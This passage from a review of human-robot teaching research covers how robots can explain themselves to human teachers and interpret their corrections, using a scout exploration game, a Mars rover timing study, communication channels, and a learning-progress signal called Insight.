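Suppose a coffee robot has learned a laptop penalty of 1, but the person working with it knows that the penalty should be 4. In situation 1, the person correctly carries the coffee along the detour. The robot scores the detour −10 and the direct route −8, so it concludes that the person has overlooked the penalty for extra steps, and it recommends the direct route. The version of RARE in the study can't reach the correct conclusion, because it considers only which parts of the robot's reward the person has missed, and not whether the person cares about something that the robot's reward leaves out.

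Giving reasons could do harm if the robot is wrong. In the Sudoku study, people mostly ignored warnings without reasons and mostly accepted warnings with them. Had the robot been wrong, the people who ignored it would have done better. A robot that isn't sure of its reward should therefore ask a question before it corrects anyone, such as: "You're taking four extra steps. Is that because of the laptop?" The person's answer might show that either the person or the robot has misunderstood.

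### The Scout Exploration Game

Yuan and colleagues built a game in which a person and three robot scouts correct each other. The person commands the scouts, which have to find a safe path across a map of 20 by 20 tiles. The scouts can also save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore tiles and collect resources. Each of these four goals has a percentage weight, and the weights add up to 100. Only the person knows the weights, and the scouts start by assuming 25% each. In every round, each scout proposes a route, and the person accepts or rejects it.

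The scouts propose the plan they currently rate best. Proposing a plan they were less sure about could teach them more, but it would give the person a less accurate idea of what the scouts currently believe and might make them look unreliable.

The scouts interpret the person's answer in two ways. Read literally, an acceptance means that the proposal is good for the person's goals. If θ is the scouts' estimate of the percentages, and f₁ and f₀ describe how well the team would do on each goal with and without the proposal, then

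$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\theta^{\top} f_1}}{e^{\beta\,\theta^{\top} f_1} + e^{\beta\,\theta^{\top} f_0}}$$

The scouts adjust θ to make the answer they received more probable. But a person who knows that the scouts are learning may choose an answer for its effect on them. The second reading therefore assumes that the person prefers answers that bring the scouts' estimate closer to the true percentages, θ*:

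$$P(m) \propto \exp\big(-\kappa\,\lVert \theta + \eta\, g(m) - \theta^{*} \rVert^{2}\big)$$

Here m is an answer, g(m) is the direction in which reading the answer literally would move the estimate, η is the step size, and κ measures how consistently the person teaches.

The two readings can conflict. Suppose there is one scout and two goals, time and exploration, and the scout estimates that the person gives each a weight of 50%. The scout proposes a route that saves 2 units of time and loses 1 unit of exploration. On the literal reading, the person should accept if they give time more than a third of the total weight. With β = 1 and η = 0.1, accepting would raise the scout's estimate for time to about 56%, and rejecting would lower it to about 41%. Someone whose true weight for time is 45% benefits from the route, but to teach the scout they should reject it, because 41% is closer to 45%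 than 56% is. A scout that takes teaching into account therefore treats an acceptance as a sign that the person's weight for time is more than about 48%.

The scouts don't know θ*, so they first make the literal update and use the resulting estimate in place of θ*. They then move the estimate a little further in the direction that distinguishes the answer they received from the other answers the person could have given.

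The route planner and the scouts' current estimates supply the content of the scouts' explanations. A separate program chooses the form from a set of templates, some of which compare the proposal with an alternative. The person rates their satisfaction after each round, and the program uses the ratings to choose later templates. It also shortens messages it repeats, as people do. Adapting the form in these ways may make the explanations more pleasant, but not necessarily easier to understand.

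### What explanations changed for each side

The 135 participants formed three groups of 45. The first saw only the proposals. The second also saw a brief reason for each, for example that a route was among the best 1% for saving time. The third saw the proposals, the brief reasons and a full explanation, which gave the proposal's drawbacks and showed how the scouts' estimates were changing. The researchers measured agreement by the rank correlation between two orderings of the goals.

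| Measure | Proposals only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts' estimate against the true values | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| When people's picture of the scouts settled | No improvement | 75% of the game | 50% of the game |
| Average playing time (minutes) | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

Without ties, a correlation of 0.2 means the scouts put 60% of the pairs of goals in the right order, and 0.5 means 75%. Both kinds of explanation helped the scouts learn, and the advantage appeared within the first quarter of the game. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant.

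From the halfway point on, participants who saw full explanations estimated the scouts' current values better than those who saw brief explanations or only proposals. Those who saw brief explanations did better than those who saw only proposals, but not until the end. Participants who saw only proposals learned nothing measurable about the scouts' values, even after about 15 rounds.

So people who understood the scouts better did not teach them better. This may be because the three yes-or-no answers in each round allow only eight combinations, and a person can pick the best one without knowing the scouts' exact estimates. Yuan and colleagues also suggest that people had no attention left for the extra detail. Either way, a brief reason seems enough for a person whose only job is to accept or reject. The full explanation, which made the game 10 minutes longer, suits someone who also has to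 know when to step in.

Trust in the scouts did not differ significantly between the groups. The scouts always reached the destination, which may have given people little reason to distrust them.

All three groups played with the same learning algorithm, so the study does not show whether reading answers as teaching works better than reading them literally. The researchers removed 13 outliers after the attention checks, seven of them from the group with full explanations, which may have made the differences look clearer than they were.

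### When to interrupt

A robot with several things to explain can say them all at the start or spread them over the work. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, use model reconciliation to decide when to give each part of the explanation. The robot finds the first action that the person wouldn't expect, gives the smallest correction that makes that action look sensible, and continues until the next surprise. Fetch would pick up the block without comment and mention its arm just before tucking it. The algorithm is also designed to keep later corrections from making earlier actions look wrong.

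In the study, people supervised a simulated Mars rover without knowing facts such as its limited storage and its need to calibrate its camera. While solving spatial puzzles, they judged whether each of 30 actions was questionable. Only two were, and the researchers had inserted those at random.

| How the rover explained itself | Correct judgements | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | 80% | 7.3 |
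| In parts, at arbitrary times | 75% | 8.8 |
| In parts, when each became relevant (three versions) | 85–87% | 4.9–5.3 |

Well-timed explanations led to significantly better judgements and lower workload. Splitting an explanation without regard to timing was worse than giving it all at once, so the benefit did not come from shorter messages alone. The researchers excluded everyone who failed to spot the two inserted actions, leaving 94 of the 150 people recruited, so the results apply to people who were paying attention.

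The rover explains itself whenever its next action would look odd, even if nothing depends on the person understanding it, while RARE speaks when the person's next action would set the task back. For the coffee robot, a sensible compromise would be to explain before the two routes separate if the person is about to step in, and otherwise to wait until the cup is on the table.

Habibian and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Struckmeier and colleagues in which short, focused spoken messages helped people find errors in a robot's policy more accurately than longer ones did.

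### Speech, motion, touch and augmented reality

The participant who missed Sawyer's warning recalled, "I just heard some sound from the robot". People can hear speech wherever they are looking, but they still have to pay attention to it. Habibian and colleagues review the alternatives to speech, and the table shows how they apply to the coffee robot.

| Channel | What the coffee robot could convey | Drawback |
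|---|---|---|
| Speech | Why it is taking the detour | People who are busy may not take it in |
| Simple sounds | That it needs help | Little room for detail |
| Motion | Which cup it is reaching for | People may misread it |
| Lights and projections | Which cells it will avoid | Poor at giving reasons |
| Augmented reality | Its planned route, drawn over the table | Usually needs a headset or a screen |
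| Touch | That it is unsure, or how hard it will press | The person has to wear or touch something |

Simple sounds can work faster than words if they follow human conventions, such as a tone that sounds like a call for help. A robot can also use motion to show what it can't do, for example by repeatedly starting to lift something that is too heavy. Lights convey even less but are easy to monitor. LEDs wrapped around each robot's arms can let one person keep track of several robots.

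Augmented reality displays information where it applies, so people don't have to look away from the task, but it doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. When Diehl and colleagues (2020) showed people simulated robot movements, participants made as many errors identifying faulty movements with augmented reality as with an ordinary screen, although they preferred augmented reality.

Touch is useful when the person already has their hands on the robot. Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) wrapped inflatable displays around the joints of a robot arm. Each display inflated when the robot was uncertain how to move that joint, so the teacher could feel where the problem was while guiding the arm. This would suit the distracted coffee demonstrator, who has to watch the cup.

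Different channels can carry different parts of the same message. A projection could shade the cells around the laptop while a wristband vibrates to signal that the robot is unsure of the penalty. The robot would still need a sentence to explain why the penalty matters.

### What teachers think the robot is learning

How people correct a robot also depends on when they think it learns from their corrections. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) classifies teaching by how often the robot updates what it knows: never, once after the session, at intervals during it, or continuously. Some systems combine several of these. The paper then compares the robot's actual update schedule with the one the teacher can see.

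The review applied the scale to 20 papers. In some, robots that weren't learning seemed to be, because they moved their gaze or gave scripted responses. Teachers adjusted their timing and exaggerated their movements for these robots, which couldn't benefit. When robots learned only after the session, teachers tended to repeat similar, overly safe demonstrations. Adding questions or requests during the session usually improved both the demonstrations and the result. The review was not systematic, and the papers differ in much more than their update schedules, so it suggests possible causes rather than establishing them.

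In the coffee example, a person might demonstrate the detour in situation 1 to a robot that updates its reward only at night. The robot goes past the laptop again on its next trip, so the person demonstrates the 18-step detour in situation 2 to make the point more strongly, even though they don't really want that route. Under the standard inference, this second demonstration implies a laptop penalty of at least 10, so the next morning the robot starts taking detours that are far too long. The robot could have prevented this by saying that it would learn from the first demonstration overnight.

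*Teaching is a Process* (2026) likewise traces such mismatches to teachers' intentions that don't fit how the robot learns. It argues for studying how people would teach before the robot's reactions influence them.

The opposite mistake is to think that a robot isn't learning when it is. *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) examined 816 statements by people who had watched learning agents. Many mistook exploration for random behaviour or assumed that an agent that kept failing had learned nothing. A teacher who believes this may tell the robot to try something else just as it is making progress.

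Their remedy is a signal called Insight, which the robot could express in the way a person shows an "Aha!" moment. It averages the size of the last N prediction errors:

$$\text{Insight}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\delta_{t-i}|$$

The error δ is the difference between the reward the robot expected before acting and the reward it expects after seeing the result. With N = 5 and all expectations starting at zero, a cleaning robot that breaks a vase for the first time and loses 1 point has an Insight of 0.2 for the next five steps. Cleaning up dirt, which earns half a point, gives an Insight of 0.1. In simulations of such a robot, Insight peaked at informative events and followed the overall course of learning. The researchers haven't yet tested whether teachers understand it.

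Insight shows how much the robot is learning, not whether what it learns is right. A coffee robot learning a laptop penalty of 1 from poor demonstrations would show the same "Aha!" as one learning a penalty of 4. If results vary at random, prediction errors also continue after there is nothing left to learn. The signal would be more useful to the teacher if the robot also stated its new estimate, for example, "I now lose 1 point for each cell beside the laptop." The teacher could then correct the number before the next trip.
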